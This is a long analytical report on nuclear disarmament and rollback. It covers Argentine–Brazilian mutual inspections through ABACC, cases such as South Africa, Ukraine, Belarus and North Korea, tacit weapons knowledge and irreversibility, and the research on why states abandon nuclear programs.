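Two military governments signed the 1980 agreement, so democratisation cannot explain how the cooperation began, but it helps to explain what happened after 1983. Argentina's armed forces had just lost the Falklands War to Britain and were facing prosecution for killings and torture, so they could not resist Alfonsín. Sarney was in a weaker position, because Brazil's generals had negotiated their departure and no voter had chosen him as president. Congress had elected Tancredo Neves, with Sarney as his running mate, and Neves died before taking office. According to the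 witnesses in Rio, Neves was more suspicious of Argentina and would probably have moved more slowly. Sarney used meetings with Alfonsín to assert authority over his own officers.

Shared distrust of the NPT best explains why the two countries chose to inspect each other. Both saw American restrictions on technology as a greater threat than each other's programs, so a joint system offered some protection from foreign pressure. In a 1985 paper, Brazil's foreign ministry suspected that Argentina wanted mutual safeguards as a way back into the nuclear market. Roberto Ornstein, the retired naval officer who had handled CNEA's international relations, agreed with most of this in Rio. He said Argentina had wanted to reassure other countries without accepting full IAEA inspection, and an agreement with Brazil was the only way to do it.

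This motive doesn't explain why they accepted IAEA inspections in 1991 and the NPT later. Economic need explains it better. Both countries had high inflation and heavy foreign debts, and their finance ministries thought the nuclear programs wasted money and scared off investors. Menem and Collor both won election in 1989 by promising to repair the economy. Economic integration was a weaker cause, because trade between the two countries was still modest when the nuclear talks began. The Iguaçu meeting also started the negotiations that led to Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, in 1991. Trade and nuclear cooperation grew together, and neither clearly caused the other.

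Mallea and his fellow editors put more weight on personal trust between the presidents and their diplomats. The Itaipu visit and the advance warnings support this view, though Sarney and Alfonsín had no common language and spoke only occasionally. Trust also carried little risk for either side, because each knew the other was far from a bomb. The editors leave open whether that trust would have survived the discovery of an industrial-scale enrichment plant.

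### How the inspections work

Each country's nuclear regulator keeps accounts of the uranium and plutonium at every plant, in a shared format. The accounts go to ABACC, which has its headquarters in Rio and an office in Buenos Aires. ABACC sends inspectors to compare the accounts with the material, much as the IAEA does. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. They work for institutions in their own countries, which lend them to ABACC for each inspection.

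ABACC reports that in 2025 it had 98 inspectors and 45 cameras, took 45 samples and carried out 119 inspections, or about 1.6 for each of the 75 facilities it covered. These facilities held 4,780 "significant quantities" of nuclear material, each roughly enough for one bomb. Most of this material is probably in new or used reactor fuel and would need further enrichment or reprocessing before anyone could make a weapon from it.

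The IAEA inspects the same plants under the four-party agreement. The two agencies coordinate their visits and share some equipment, but each draws its own conclusions. Their officials met in Rio on 3 November 2026 with the regulators and foreign ministries of both countries for the 24th meeting of the committee that oversees the agreement. Training is also partly joint. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), Brazilian inspectors took a general safeguards course that year, Argentine inspectors studied seals and cameras, and ABACC held a workshop on inspecting fuel fabrication plants in both countries.

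### What reciprocity adds, and where it fails

Both countries could accept mutual inspection because neither had a privileged position. The NPT, by contrast, requires inspections of Brazil but not of the United States. Under ABACC, a Brazilian official who let an Argentine inspector into an enrichment plant knew that a Brazilian inspector would enter Argentina's plant at Pilcaniyeu on the same terms. An inspector who asked for something unreasonable could expect the same demand at home. Both countries also had commercial secrets to protect, so each had a reason to respect the other's.

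Argentina also has a strong motive to inspect Brazil carefully, because a Brazilian bomb would threaten it more than almost any other country. Argentine specialists know from their own work what a secret enrichment plant would need.

ABACC's weakness is that the two governments it inspects also run it. If both wanted to hide something, they could instruct their inspectors to overlook it. Suppose ABACC had a 60% chance of detecting a diversion of uranium and the IAEA had an independent 50% chance. Together they would have an 80% chance of detecting it (1 − 0.4 × 0.5). If the governments colluded, only the IAEA's 50% chance would remain. Shared cameras and seals lower the combined chance even without collusion, since one faulty device could mislead both agencies.

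Outright collusion is unlikely, because each country would have to help its main regional rival get a bomb. A more realistic danger is that one country may not challenge the other, for fear of damaging relations. When the Cachimbo shafts were reported in 1986, Argentina asked for an explanation and accepted Brazil's answer that they were for nuclear waste. Ornstein admitted in Rio that Argentina had doubted this, because the shafts didn't look suitable for waste. Alfonsín's government decided that a public dispute would damage the relationship. It was probably right about Brazil's intentions, but it had put good relations ahead of finding out. The IAEA has less reason to do that, so the four-party agreement makes up for a weakness that ABACC could not correct alone.

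### Resende and the Additional Protocol

In 2004, Brazil and the IAEA disagreed over inspections of Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio. The government had put panels around the centrifuges and would not let the agency's inspectors see the machines, saying it was protecting a Brazilian design from industrial spies. Late that year, the two sides agreed that inspectors could examine the pipes and valves around the centrifuges but not the centrifuges themselves.

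Inspectors can still do most of their work with the panels in place. They can check the U-235 balance by measuring what enters and leaves the plant, as the IAEA did in South Africa. Particles wiped from nearby surfaces would reveal enrichment to bomb level. But the panels make it harder to judge how much the plant could produce, and so whether it might have processed undeclared uranium. Critics suspected that Brazil's real reason for the panels was to hide the origin of its centrifuges. This is plausible because the parallel program bought European blueprints, but a foreign origin would embarrass Brazil without being evidence of a weapon.

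Brazil has also refused the Additional Protocol. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out further commitments until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Argentina has long held off signing too, partly because signing alone would strain the partnership. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate rules on nuclear exports, agreed that buyers of enrichment technology could for the time being rely on a regional system like ABACC instead of the Protocol.

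That was generous, because ABACC mainly checks declared material and the Protocol is meant to detect undeclared material. Brazil's complaint that the nuclear powers have not met their NPT obligations is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether Brazil has an undeclared plant.

### The nuclear submarine

The Brazilian navy has wanted a nuclear-powered submarine since 1979, and the project gave it a military use for enriched uranium other than a bomb. The submarine would carry ordinary weapons. The NPT allows members without nuclear weapons to have such submarines, though none has ever operated one. Inspectors cannot easily check uranium inside a warship's reactor, which may be at sea for months and whose design the navy wants to keep secret.

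Safeguards agreements allow a state to use nuclear material for a military purpose other than weapons if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA. Brazil opened formal talks on such an arrangement in 2022, and ABACC would help apply it. South Korea has since notified the IAEA that it wants similar talks (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026), so whatever Brazil obtains will influence other cases.

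The arrangement will have to specify when inspectors lose access to the fuel and when they regain it. If the navy alone controls the uranium from enrichment until the end of the reactor's life, it could divert some and claim that the missing material was at sea. The risk is smaller if inspectors can follow the fuel until workers seal it into the reactor and can count it again after its removal. Brazil says it will use low-enriched fuel, which cannot be used directly in a bomb. But low-enriched fuel can contain just under 20% U-235, and reaching that level takes most of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium, so the level of enrichment gives only limited reassurance.

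Delays to the submarine have given the negotiators time. On 19 August 2026 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva visited Aramar and promised money for the submarine, three months after his government cut the defence budget by 4.4 billion reais. At the time, the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun gave the target date as 2037. A month later, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reported that the boat was 13 years late and that the navy needed another $194 million a year. Builders have finished a trial section of the hull to test materials and welding before making the real ones, according to Petronotícias' *A NUCLEP DÁ UM PASSO A FRENTE*.

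### The bomb returns to Brazilian politics

In 2025 a member of Brazil's Congress filed a constitutional amendment to revoke the country's non-proliferation agreements and allow a nuclear deterrent, according to Terra's *O Brasil tem bomba nuclear?* (2026). The subject reached a much larger audience on 26 August 2026, when Renan Santos, a presidential candidate, said on television that Brazil would have to discuss having atomic bombs if it wanted to be among the world's five leading nations. Penteado and Moreira (2026) reported in *Renan defende arma nuclear por "soberania" e contra "cobiça" sobre o Brasil* that he was willing to ignore both the treaties and the constitution. Jovem Pan's *Renan Santos defende programa atômico para o Brasil* quotes him as saying more cautiously in a later interview that Brazil could eventually leave the NPT or break it, but that this was a matter for more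 than eight years ahead.

Enéas Carneiro, a doctor who stood for president three times between 1989 and 1998, campaigned for a Brazilian bomb before Santos did. Correio Braziliense's *Renan Santos repete Enéas Carneiro com ideia de bomba atômica nacional* (2026) sets out the steps this would require. Three-fifths of each house of Congress would have to approve a constitutional amendment in two separate votes, and Brazil would then have to leave the NPT and the Treaty of Tlatelolco and deal with its commitments to Argentina under ABACC. Clarita Costa Maia, a legal adviser to the Senate, told the newspaper that leaving a treaty was legally possible but politically damaging.

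JC's opinion article *O direito de fazer a pergunta* (2026) asks whether Russia would have behaved the same way if Ukraine had kept a working deterrent, and argues that Brazilians should at least be free to discuss one. But Brazil, unlike Ukraine, has no powerful neighbour with claims on its territory. According to Gallas's *Por que o Brasil não tem bomba atômica, como propõe Renan Santos?* (2026), Brazil never built a bomb because it faced no external threat and the program cost too much. A Brazilian weapons program could create such a threat, because Argentina, whose inspectors would probably be among the first to notice it, could restart its own program.

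## Whether a nuclear capability can be given up for good

Every state in these cases kept some of its expertise or facilities. Brazilian politicians could debate a bomb in 2026 partly because Brazil had never stopped enriching uranium. Even if a government destroys its warheads, ships its uranium abroad and scraps its centrifuges, its engineers keep what they have learned, and few governments would close the universities, power stations and arms factories where they work.

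What a state keeps determines its latency, or how long it would need to build or rebuild a weapon. A determined government would work on every part at once, so the total time depends on the slowest part. A state that needs five years to produce fissile material and two years to make the rest of the weapon would have a bomb after about five years, or after only two if it had kept its old uranium. Other governments care most about how much of that time remains when they find out. If they discover the effort after one year, they have four years to respond in the first case and one year in the second.

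Giving up a nuclear capability "for good" can mean making a return impossible, making it slow, or making it visible early enough for others to react. Removing nuclear material and plants makes a return slow, and inspection makes it visible. Whether anything can make it impossible depends on what happens to the knowledge of how to build the weapons.

### Whether weapons can be "disinvented"

In 1987 the international relations scholar Barry Buzan wrote that nuclear weapons could not be "disinvented", and he dismissed disarmament as "a non-starter" except for propaganda and limited reductions. According to *A theory of nuclear disarmament*, he argued that people will always know how to make the weapons and that no authority above states can stop one of them from making them again, so a government that disarms must trust its rivals indefinitely. The Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve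 Almost Nonissues*, written when the world had almost 50,000 warheads, adds that a state with hidden weapons or bomb material would gain an extraordinary advantage after a ban.

*A theory of nuclear disarmament* replies that South Africa and three post-Soviet states gave up their arsenals within a few years of Buzan's prediction. That refutes the prediction but not his premise about knowledge, since South Africa's engineers still knew how to build the weapons after de Klerk ordered them dismantled. *Not Stuck with Nuclear Weapons*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that people can abandon a bad idea without forgetting it. Its example is the physicist Edward Teller's proposal to melt Arctic ice with hydrogen bombs to dig seaports. This differs from the case of nuclear weapons because no government feared that a rival would carry out Teller's proposal first.

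Some supporters of disarmament accept that knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons will last and hope to use it for "virtual deterrence", in which states with few or no weapons would deter each other through their ability to rebuild. Christopher Ford, an American arms control specialist quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, doubts that this would work, because a former nuclear power could find it "terribly hard to re-learn" weapons design after a long break.

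### Knowledge that documents do not carry

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi challenged Buzan's premise. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and pass on in person. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it, and nobody learns to ride from written instructions. If bomb-making depends on such skills, a state will lose them when its last practitioners die without training successors. A state that stopped for perhaps two generations would then have to reinvent the weapon, even if it had kept all the documents.

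MacKenzie sets out the evidence at length in *Knowing Machines*, a collection of his essays, beginning with Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs. In 1942 the physicists thought the work would be easy once they had the fissile material, and the first staffing plan provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some were purifying plutonium, which the planners had expected to happen elsewhere, but many were solving engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

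Attempts to copy the American bomb provide a better test, because the countries involved started with the explicit knowledge. The Soviet Union had a detailed description from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for it at Los Alamos. Its scientists still had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and they took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and its program took five years. In 1944 British planners expected to need fewer than 400 staff for all atomic research. By 1952 the program employed over 5,000 people, more than 1,000 of them on weapons, and its finished bomb differed from the American one it had set out to copy.

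Weapons designers described the same dependence on experience when MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former laboratory staff. They said computer models only approximate a nuclear explosion, and designers learn from senior colleagues and from tests how to judge the results. The historian Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article published by the CIA, that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer. The United States had only about fifty good designers at the height of the Cold War.

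Weapons laboratories' judgement can slip after only three years without testing. During a voluntary pause that began in 1958, some senior staff left and the younger ones came to trust their calculations more. When testing resumed, an explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons.

### How much time the missing skills cost

The evidence shows that copying a bomb is harder than reading about one, but not how much harder. Nearly every program had to produce its own fissile material while it learned to design weapons, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. The designers also had a motive to stress judgement, because many of them opposed a ban on testing. MacKenzie answers that neither the few who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists denied the role of tacit knowledge.

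Later programs also had help that Los Alamos lacked. In the "Nth Country Experiment" of the 1960s, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the American laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to produce a credible design using only unclassified information. They succeeded, but only on paper, so the experiment tested the part of the work that depends most on explicit knowledge.

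Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had ample computing power, published research, weapons-related software and a great deal of specialised Western equipment. It still had no bomb after about fifteen years, and its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people. This supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, though Israel had also set the program back by bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

Black-market and donated weapon designs have helped recipients less than they hoped. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and enough HEU for two bombs in 1982, but Dennis thinks this did little to speed up its program. Libya had design documents but nobody able to use them. But a government can hire people who have the skills, and Dennis believes Iran did so when it brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist.

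MacKenzie and Spinardi concede much of this. People starting a new program know that a bomb is possible, which the Americans did not know in 1942, and they can draw on skills from nuclear power and conventional weapons. A state content with a crude bomb might avoid most of the difficulties. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, they say that South Africa took such short cuts to some extent.

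Dennis calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper", and the record supports him. Britain, the Soviet Union, France, China and Pakistan all lacked some of the skills at the start but eventually built a bomb. Losing the skills delays a state's return to nuclear weapons by years, and the delay matters most if the state has also lost its fissile material.

### Degrees of irreversibility

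Governments have called for "irreversible" disarmament since at least 2000, when the NPT's review conference adopted it as a principle, but they have seldom said what the word means. In the early 2020s Britain and Norway paid for research on the question. One resulting paper, Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), starts from a scale that the British organisation VERTIC proposed in 2011, which ranks disarmament by how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. The scale runs from taking warheads apart but keeping the components and factories to giving up all means of production. Ritchie extends it to limits on civilian enrichment and reactors, although the NPT protects a right to peaceful nuclear energy.

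No point on the scale guarantees permanence. Ritchie accepts that a state willing to make any sacrifice could probably rebuild its capability, so he follows an international working group in distinguishing "total" irreversibility, which nobody can achieve, from an "adequate" level. He also notes that a state may be able to rearm without wanting to, and he thinks this unwillingness can become very hard to reverse if a society comes to see nuclear weapons as shameful, as Britain now sees slavery.

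Ritchie describes a weapons program as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs that falls apart unless people keep working on it. In "weak decline" production stops but the parts remain, and a government can easily restart it. In "strong decline" the plants are gone, the specialists have left and the links between them have broken. His example is the United States in the 1990s, when senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons and expertise declined until Congress and the government stepped in. This is good evidence that neglect can erode a program and that a determined government can halt the erosion. As Ritchie acknowledges, no established nuclear power has reached strong decline.

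### South Africa: uranium without bomb-makers

South Africa destroyed its bombs but kept the uranium from them. In 2015 the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, reported that about 220 kg of weapons-grade material remained in a vault at Pelindaba. That was enough for four bomb cores of the size South Africa once used. The country had consumed some of the original stock as reactor fuel and in making medical isotopes.

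American officials worried mainly about theft. In November 2007 two groups of armed men broke into the Pelindaba site, and one group shot an employee in the emergency control centre. Neither group reached the uranium. From 2011 President Barack Obama wrote to President Jacob Zuma urging him to give up the uranium, and offered to help convert it into a safer form. Zuma declined, and at a 2012 nuclear security summit he said that South Africa's obligations allowed it to enrich uranium to any level for peaceful purposes.

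The uranium would let South Africa skip the slowest step in building a bomb, but the IAEA counts it, so inspectors would probably notice if a large amount disappeared. The country has also destroyed most of its weapons records, and its bomb-makers stopped work around 1990. An engineer who was 35 then is 71 in 2026. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the skills might take two generations to lose, and South Africa is now more than halfway through that period. In another twenty years, it will probably have no one left who has built a weapon.

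### Ukraine: expertise without bomb material

Ukraine still has nuclear engineers, power reactors and a missile industry, but it sent the last of its highly enriched uranium to Russia in 2012 and has no plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel.

In November 2024 The Times of London reported on a Ukrainian briefing paper that claimed the country could make a simple bomb within months. Oleksii Yizhak of a government research institute, who wrote the paper, estimated that Ukraine's spent reactor fuel contained seven tonnes of plutonium. The newspaper cited Western experts who thought Ukraine would need at least five years to build a weapon and the means to deliver it. Ukraine's foreign ministry said the country was not developing nuclear weapons and did not intend to.

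Five years is a more plausible estimate than a few months for Ukraine to build a nuclear weapon. The shorter estimate is based on treating the plutonium in spent fuel as almost ready for use, but Ukraine would first have to build a heavily shielded plant to extract it, within range of Russian missiles. IAEA inspectors track the fuel, and Russia would have strong reason to watch for such a plant and attack it.

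### Belarus: the weapons that Russia could send back

On 25 March 2023 Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus. In June he said the first warheads had arrived, and in December Lukashenka said the deliveries were complete. Removing the Soviet weapons had taken almost five years. Preparations for the return of nuclear weapons had begun in 2022, when Belarusians voted in a tightly controlled referendum to drop the constitution's commitment to a nuclear-free country.

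Putin says that Russia keeps control of the warheads. If so, Belarus is only a host, as it was in the 1990s, and remains in the NPT. Independent analysts have found satellite evidence of a rebuilt storage site near Asipovichy but have not been able to confirm that any warheads are there. In December 2025 Lukashenka announced that Russia had also delivered the Oreshnik, a missile that can carry nuclear warheads. While president of Poland, Andrzej Duda had already asked the United States to station nuclear weapons there.

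The measures that slow rearmament did not apply to Belarus, because it did not have to rebuild anything. It had transferred its weapons in the 1990s to Russia, which kept its own arsenal, and returning nuclear weapons to Belarus required only the consent of the two countries' presidents.

Belarus, which has never made a nuclear weapon, would find it much harder to build one. But it still has a stock of highly enriched uranium at the Sosny institute near Minsk. It promised in 2010 to give up this uranium, then suspended the removal in 2011.

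### North Korea: a freeze that kept the plants intact

North Korea never gave up its nuclear program, but it stopped part of it for eight years. Under the Agreed Framework, signed with the United States on 21 October 1994, it shut down its small reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors. In return it was to receive fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. IAEA inspectors lived near the site and monitored about 8,000 used fuel rods stored in sealed canisters.

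In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment program, and the oil shipments stopped. That December North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, restarted the reactor and extracted plutonium from the stored rods. It tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006, less than four years after the inspectors left.

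The freeze made North Korea's return to its nuclear program visible, since the world knew within days that the seals were gone. It did little to slow the return, because the plants and fuel were still there and the staff had kept their jobs. This was weak decline in Ritchie's sense. But nobody maintained the building sites of the two larger reactors, and North Korea never finished either one. The inspectors also could not see the enrichment program, which used centrifuge technology from Khan and lay outside the frozen site.

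### What each state achieved

None of these states made a return impossible. The table shows how far each made it slow or visible.

| State | What it kept | Is a return slow? | Would others see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | About 220 kg of HEU in 2015, few experienced bomb-makers | Partly, as skills fade | Yes, through IAEA accounts of the HEU |
| Ukraine | Reactors, engineers, missile industry | Yes, for lack of separated material | Probably, through inspectors and Russian surveillance |
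| Kazakhstan | Uranium mines and a fuel plant | Yes | Probably, through inspections |
| Belarus | A stock of HEU at Sosny | Partly for its own bomb, since it has HEU but has never made a weapon; no for hosting Russia's | Partly, since Russia announced the deployment but nobody outside has counted the warheads |
| Libya | Uranium ore concentrate | Yes | Only when inspectors can travel safely |
| Argentina and Brazil | Enrichment plants and trained staff | No | Yes at declared plants, through ABACC and the IAEA |
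| North Korea | Reactor, reprocessing plant, spent fuel | No | Yes at Yongbyon, no for secret enrichment |

Libya shows that inspectors can lose track of nuclear material after a state has disarmed. In March 2023 IAEA inspectors found that about 2.5 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate had disappeared from a site in the south that the government did not control. They had planned to visit the year before but postponed the trip because of fighting. Forces in eastern Libya soon said that they had found the drums of concentrate a few kilometres away. The material could not be used in a weapon without the conversion and enrichment equipment that Libya had given up in 2004, so the delay in discovering the loss did little harm.

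## Which motives explain the decisions

A state that could rebuild a weapon stays disarmed only while it wants to, so its reasons for stopping help predict how long it will hold back. Scholars began studying these reasons partly because earlier forecasts had been so wrong. According to van der Meer (2011), in *Not That Bad*, experts in the first decades of the Cold War expected 20 to 25 nuclear powers before long, yet today there are nine. Many forecasters had assumed that states able to build a bomb would want one.

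### Five candidate motives

Most of the debate starts from a 1996 article by the American political scientist Scott Sagan, *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* Sagan compared three models, based on security, the domestic interests of politicians and agencies, and the bomb's symbolic value. Each model also suggests a reason for stopping. Later writers have added outside pressure and split the security model in two, making five possible explanations.

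The simplest explanation is a low or falling threat, which is the one de Klerk gave for South Africa. It fits Ukraine badly. Long and Grillot point out that Russia had about three times Ukraine's population, output and military strength. Some analysts thought Ukraine's 20 armoured divisions could defend at most about 600 km of border, while its borders with Russia and Belarus alone were 2,500 km long. If states simply arm against stronger neighbours, Ukraine should have kept whatever nuclear weapons it had.

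An ally's protection can make a bomb unnecessary, and an ally can also discourage a state from building one by threatening to withdraw that protection. Gene Gerzhoy, a political scientist, argued in 2015 that such threats restrained West Germany. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, rate each potential nuclear state on the threat it faced, its strength relative to its adversaries, and the protection it had from allies. They can therefore distinguish a state that felt safe from one that felt threatened but protected. The distinction matters now because protection can weaken without any change in the threat. According to AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, guarantees substantially lower the likelihood of a state seeking the bomb, but they are eroding. Finland plans to drop its ban on hosting nuclear weapons, and Poland's prime minister, Donald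 Tusk, has indicated that Poland might consider acquiring its own nuclear weapons.

Sanctions raise the cost of a nuclear weapons program, and rewards increase what a government can gain by ending it. Most of the statistical work concerns these incentives.

Etel Solingen explains nuclear choices by domestic politics and economic opening. She argues that exporters and investors want foreign loans, markets and technology, so they oppose an expensive program that would put these at risk. State employees, the armed forces and firms that compete with imports have more to lose from opening the economy and more reason to support the program. Her account fits Argentina and Brazil, where newly elected presidents needed investors, but it fits South Africa less well, because business took no part in the nuclear question there. Long and Grillot also doubt the related idea that democracies are less willing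 to own nuclear weapons. When they wrote in 2000, most nuclear powers were democracies, and many dictatorships had no bomb.

The last candidate motive is norms. Maria Rost Rublee argues that the NPT and the diplomacy around it changed what leaders thought a respectable state should do. A senior Ukrainian official, quoted in *A theory of nuclear disarmament*, said that disarming would give Ukraine "a kind of passport to the international community of civilized nations". This motive is hard to separate from fear of sanctions. Van der Meer credits the NPT with creating a moral taboo, but adds that states that break it face political, economic and possibly military reactions. A leader may obey the rule out of fear of those reactions without sharing the taboo.

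### What the cross-national studies found

Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* helped establish nuclear reversal as a subject of study in 2002. Levite found that a surprisingly large number of states had stopped pursuing nuclear weapons. He argued that many had been "hedging", or keeping the option of a bomb open without deciding to build one. He credited their restraint mainly to a political climate that the United States had created, and warned that some might start again. He mainly advised governments to buy time, since a hedging state may never decide whether to build a bomb.

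*The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation* (Müller and Schmidt, 2010) surveys states that gave up nuclear weapon activities. Drawing on their work, Van der Meer reports that most states with programs eventually ended them, and that very few have had weapons-related activities since the second half of the 1980s. The timing does not favour any one motive, because the Cold War was ending, military governments in Latin America were giving way to civilian ones, and more states were joining the NPT.

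Rupal Mehta's dissertation, *Deproliferation Dynamics*, tests the effect of outside pressure using all nuclear weapons activity from 1945 to 2007. It finds that nearly three times as many states stopped their programs as kept them. If the states that kept going are roughly the nine that have weapons today, about 25 stopped. In Mehta's bargaining model, a government that places a low value on the bomb will accept rewards for stopping, while one that values it highly will accept them only if it thinks an attack is likely. In her data, political and military rewards were associated with a higher probability of stopping, while sanctions and military force may have reduced it.

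Mehta's later book, *Delaying Doomsday*, puts more weight on combining sanctions and rewards. The Naval Postgraduate School (2020), announcing a talk she gave there, summarised the book's argument as being about both, especially when the use of force remains possible. Rewards should also let a leader claim some success from ending a costly program. A review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* calls the evidence overwhelming but objects that the data record sanctions only as present or absent, so penalties on a few individuals count the same as shutting whole industries out of world trade. The review adds that fear of attack is one reason states want the bomb, and that the book does not resolve this problem.

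*The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics 2021) used data from 1945 to 2012 to estimate the effects of several policies at once, because a state may face sanctions, threats and offers in the same year. It also counted cases in which a state sped up its program, which earlier work had mostly treated as failures. Lasting commitments to cooperate did most to encourage rollback, and coercion carried the greatest risk of backfiring, although some rewards failed and some threats did not backfire. Petrovics attributes the difference to what the target infers from each policy. An agreement on nuclear energy supplies energy and also suggests that the other side is friendly, while a threat confirms that the state has an enemy.

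"Rollback" in this study includes even small steps away from a weapon, so the finding applies to slowing a program as well as ending it. North Korea's 1994 freeze would presumably qualify, although the country tested a bomb twelve years later.

Mattiacci and Jones study how states move back and forth between pursuing a bomb, acquiring one and giving up. They find that latency makes a state more likely to seek a weapon and also more likely to reverse, because a state that can restart easily loses less by stopping. Argentina and Brazil, which kept their enrichment plants, fit this well. They also find that the non-proliferation regime discourages states from starting a program but makes those that already have one less likely to stop. This is a problem for the view that norms drove the reversals. One possible reason for the finding is that the regime deters less committed governments, so those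 that start anyway are unusually determined.

*Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), a formal model of bargaining, implies that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would otherwise follow. In the model, deals are most likely when a program is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success, and late deals hold because breaking one would bring immediate conflict. Libya made its deal while its program was rudimentary, which fits the model. It is much less clear whether war would have followed without a deal, since Washington had made no explicit threat.

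### Why the numbers settle less than they seem to

The finding that rewards outperform sanctions could arise even if sanctions work, because governments choose which states to sanction. Suppose 20 states badly want a bomb and another 20 want one only mildly. Without sanctions, 10% of the first group and 60% of the second would stop, and sanctions raise each figure by ten percentage points. If other governments sanction 16 of the determined states and only four of the mild ones, 30% of the sanctioned states would stop, compared with 50% of the unsanctioned ones.

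| | Determined states that stop | Mild states that stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 states under sanctions | 16 × 20% = 3.2 | 4 × 70% = 2.8 | 6 of 20, or 30% |
| 20 states without sanctions | 4 × 10% = 0.4 | 16 × 60% = 9.6 | 10 of 20, or 50% |

In Mehta's model, governments direct threats and sanctions mainly at states that place a high value on the bomb. Sanctions would therefore appear to make reversal less likely, even if they made it more likely both among these states and among others. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but nobody can measure directly how badly a government wants a weapon.

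Scholars also disagree about which states had a program. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that intelligence agencies, and the many studies that relied on them, saw an intention to build weapons where there was little or none. Counting a state that never wanted a bomb as having stopped makes whatever policy it faced look effective. If ten of the 25 or so states that stopped belong in that group, the ratio of states that stopped to states that kept their weapons falls from nearly three to less than two. Brazil is hard to code because its air force and navy wanted different things.

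A dataset built from public sources will also miss many offers that were refused or never delivered, and so will overstate how often offers succeed. Libya's 1999 offer became widely known only when Martin Indyk wrote about it five years later, and South Africa drew up a list of rewards that it never delivered. A sample of states with programs will understate how often threats succeed, because it leaves out any government that fear of sanctions kept from starting one. Petrovics acknowledges that coercion may have this deterrent benefit.

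There have been about 25 reversals over six decades, and the five motives often operate together, so much of the argument has to depend on case studies. The statistics give good reason to doubt that pressure alone works, but weaker support for any ranking of the other motives.

### Four states that stopped earlier

West Germany, South Korea, Taiwan and Sweden make useful comparisons because all four faced a serious threat when they decided against building nuclear weapons. The first three relied on the United States for protection.

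According to an article from the Hoover Institution, West Germany renounced nuclear weapons to get things it wanted more. It could not have entered the Western alliance in the 1950s without promising not to make them, and repeating the promise in the NPT was a condition of Ostpolitik, its policy of reconciliation with the Soviet bloc. Others stress coercion, since Washington threatened to abandon the alliance. West Germans also held mass protests, and the opposition Social Democrats campaigned against a German bomb. Protest alone would probably not have been enough, because the governing Christian Democrats gave way only reluctantly.

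South Korea began a secret program in the early 1970s, as the United States was withdrawing some of its troops from the country, and under American pressure it dropped plans to buy a French reprocessing plant. American officials forced Taiwan to shut down a research reactor in 1988 after a senior nuclear scientist defected with details of secret work. Both governments took some persuading, so American pressure probably mattered more than their own calculation, though Hoover may be right that a bomb would have made both less secure by provoking hostility, above all from China.

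Sweden, which had no formal ally to lose, gave up its program while the Soviet Union was building up its nuclear forces and many Europeans doubted that the United States would risk a nuclear war for them. A large public campaign divided the country and isolated the bomb's strongest supporters. Sweden is therefore the best evidence that domestic politics and norms can outweigh a threat, although it gave up a program rather than a finished weapon.

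### How close each case comes to the hard one

In *A theory of nuclear disarmament*, Kjølv Egeland devised the "hard case" described in the opening section to judge how much past cases reveal about the established nuclear powers. The table applies its three features to the nuclear cases and to his other precedents. He rates the three post-Soviet states as a group. He does not include Taiwan, but it never had a weapon and would rate the same as the other reversals.

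| Case | Complete arsenal given up | Active weapons industry | Public culture of deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Yes | Largely | Barely, because the program was secret |
| Ukraine | Yes | Partly; the strongest of the three | Partly, from Soviet times |
| Belarus and Kazakhstan | Yes | Partly | Partly, from Soviet times |
| Libya, Argentina, Brazil, West Germany, South Korea, Sweden | No; partly on a loose reading | No; partly on a loose reading | No |
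| American and Russian arms reductions | No | Partly at most | No |
| Bans on biological weapons, landmines and cluster munitions | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807 | Nearly | Nearly | Nearly |

The low rating for arms reductions is the most useful result, because many diplomats assume that the nuclear powers can reach zero by continuing to cut. Egeland argues that a government can cut thousands of warheads while its weapons makers prosper and its leaders keep telling the public that deterrence is essential. For example, when President Obama signed the New START treaty in 2010, he promised to keep an effective deterrent. Egeland acknowledges that a smaller arsenal may leave its supporters with less influence.

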